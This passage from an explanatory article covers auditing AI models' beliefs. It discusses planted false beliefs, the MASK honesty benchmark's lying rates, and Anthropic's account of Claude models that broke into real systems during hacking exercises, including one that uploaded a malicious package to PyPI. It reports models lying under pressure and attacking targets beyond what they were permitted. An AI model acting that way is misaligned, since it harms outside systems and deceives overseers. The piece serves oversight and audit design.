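| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up well | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held up | Yes |
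| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Some results in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the original model already found several of those falsehoods plausible. A probe that detects a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have responded to those words. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers, which could hide cases where a model wavered between two beliefs.

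They did not compare their models with a knowledge graph, but their examples suggest how such an audit would go. Indonesia joined BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025, so an up-to-date graph would probably conflict with the planted claim. The auditor would then probably blame outdated training data. A question about where Dustin Johnson plays could reveal the second falsehood, since he did join LIV Golf, but the model's answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Graphs rarely record baking temperatures or what Roman concrete absorbs, so the auditor probably couldn't settle those claims.

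Repeating and rewording the questions wouldn't reveal a belief's origin, because the answers of a model trained on documents can support a planted belief as consistently as a genuine one. An auditor who doesn't know the topic of a rare falsehood is unlikely to find it by random sampling.

A planted story has many supporting details, so it can give an auditor more suspicious triples to find than a single false claim would. Careless planting also leaves traces. When Slocum and colleagues left out the ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each planted document, the model tended to bring up the falsehood in answers to unrelated questions. An open crawl might well have detected this, but an attacker could take both precautions.

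If the auditor has a version of the model from before the suspicious training, the best approach is to ask both versions about the same entities and investigate what changed. This comparison won't help if the falsehood was already in the original training data. A good test of the method would be for one team to plant falsehoods in a model and another to audit it without knowing the topics.

### Mistakes and lies

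A graph contains no information about what a model believes, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a lie. The Conner House, which is in Michigan, illustrates the possibilities:

| Model believes | Model states | Graph's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Michigan | Supported | Honest and correct |
| Oklahoma | Oklahoma | Contradicted | Honest mistake |
| Michigan | Oklahoma | Contradicted | Lie, if meant to mislead |
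| Oklahoma | Michigan | Supported | Lie that happens to be true, if meant to mislead |

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief in order to make someone else accept it. Each of their 1,500 examples combines a known fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as writing a press statement for an organization that would benefit from the false figure.

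Researchers first record what the model states under pressure. Separately, they ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the answer from each response. Software then compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the known answer to measure accuracy.

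Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the main models compared was clearly honest more than 46% of the time. The remaining cases included lies, evasions and examples where the model had no consistent belief. All of these models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. It is still useful to measure honesty separately from accuracy, because across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to lie more.

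Part of that trend may come from the scoring. MASK counts a statement as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief that it contradicts. Smaller models were less consistent, so fewer of their answers could count as lies. MASK also builds the intent to mislead into the situation and doesn't check whether the model has that intent. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request may be following instructions without intending to mislead anyone, although readers would be misled either way.

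Ren and colleagues checked the automatic results against their own labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But all of this assumes models answer neutral questions honestly. If a model gave the same false answer in every setting, MASK would record that answer as a belief. MASK also doesn't measure lies of omission, so it couldn't explain why GPT-5.4 returned so many empty lists about people.

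A graph audit can identify facts that a model consistently gets right when nobody pressures it. An honesty test can then check whether the model contradicts those facts under pressure. If it does, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

In one of the six kinds of situation in MASK, testers don't need to ask the model what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Public knowledge graphs don't contain those facts, and they also lack many of the beliefs that matter most for safety.

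### Beliefs about the model's own situation

A model's beliefs about whether its surroundings are real, what it has permission to do and who is watching can affect how much harm it does. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which such beliefs were central. Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in the instructions that they had no internet access. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real systems.

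In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now regrets drawing such strong conclusions "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

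Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies were asked directly, but the difference is still large.

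This is a serious problem for any audit that questions a model in new conversations. Such an audit would have found that Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, even though the copy doing the damage kept reasoning as if it were in a simulation.

Correcting the belief might not have been enough either. Anthropic replayed the incident from shortly before the model committed to the upload, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the permitted environment in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told explicitly that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

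Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Wikidata might have confirmed that the company existed, but it would not have shown whether the model had permission to attack it.

### Building a private reference

An organization could build its own reference for the systems it runs, recording facts such as which servers belong to an exercise, whether they can reach the internet, and which accounts the model may use. The organization controls these systems, so it could keep some lists complete and apply the closed-world assumption to them. A server missing from the list of permitted targets would then be off limits.

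These facts would have to come from measurements. In the Claude incidents, the plan for the exercise presumably matched the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access. A reference copied from the plan would have marked the model's false belief as supported. Network logs would have shown that there was internet access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were permitted targets, so someone would first have had to list them.

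The entries would also need times, because access can change during a run that lasts 10 hours or more. Software could help turn internal documents into triples, as Jiang and colleagues did with news and books, but it makes many mistakes. In samples they checked by hand, only 76% of the facts extracted from news and 61% of those from books were accurate. People would have to check any entry that an important decision depends on.

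An overseer would have to ask the model these questions while it works. Anthropic's investigators did this after the fact by copying the transcript up to a chosen point, adding a question and collecting the answer, without changing the original run. The answers depended on the wording. "What's going on?" often produced a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators promised that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. An auditor should therefore word each question in several ways and test whether changing the evidence changes what the model does.

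Outsiders would need access to the reference and the transcripts, because a developer could otherwise leave out inconvenient facts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. The model should not be able to read the reference, or the audit would test only whether it can repeat the entries.

### What an audit report should disclose

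A single accuracy score is of little use to an overseer who wasn't involved in the audit. Besides the model's version and the prompts, the report should give:

- **The purpose and scope:** what decision the audit was meant to inform, how the auditor chose the subjects, and which kinds of belief it didn't test.
- **The reference:** its edition and date, any facts the auditor removed or corrected, and the rule for missing entries in each relation.
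- **All three verdicts:** the numbers of supported, contradicted and undecided statements, with the resulting bounds on precision.
- **The thresholds:** every cut-off for confidence or similarity, and how the results change under stricter and looser ones. Wei and colleagues' deletion scores show why this matters.
- **The judge's errors:** how often people agreed with each kind of verdict, and on how many examples.
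- **The conditions:** whether the model answered in a new conversation or during a task, and whether it had a reason to mislead.
- **Serious errors:** a separate list of the false statements most likely to cause harm, however rare they are, and how the auditor looked for them.
- **Independence:** who paid for the audit, what access the auditor had, and whether the developer could have trained the model on the questions. MASK's makers keep 500 of their examples private to help detect this.

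The auditor should also publish the individual statements and verdicts so that others can recheck them, unless doing so would expose sensitive information. A public list of deleted facts would reveal the information the developer was supposed to remove, and a list of an organization's servers and accounts would help attackers. In those cases, the auditor can publish the totals and the method, and give the full record to a regulator or second auditor who can repeat a sample of the checks.
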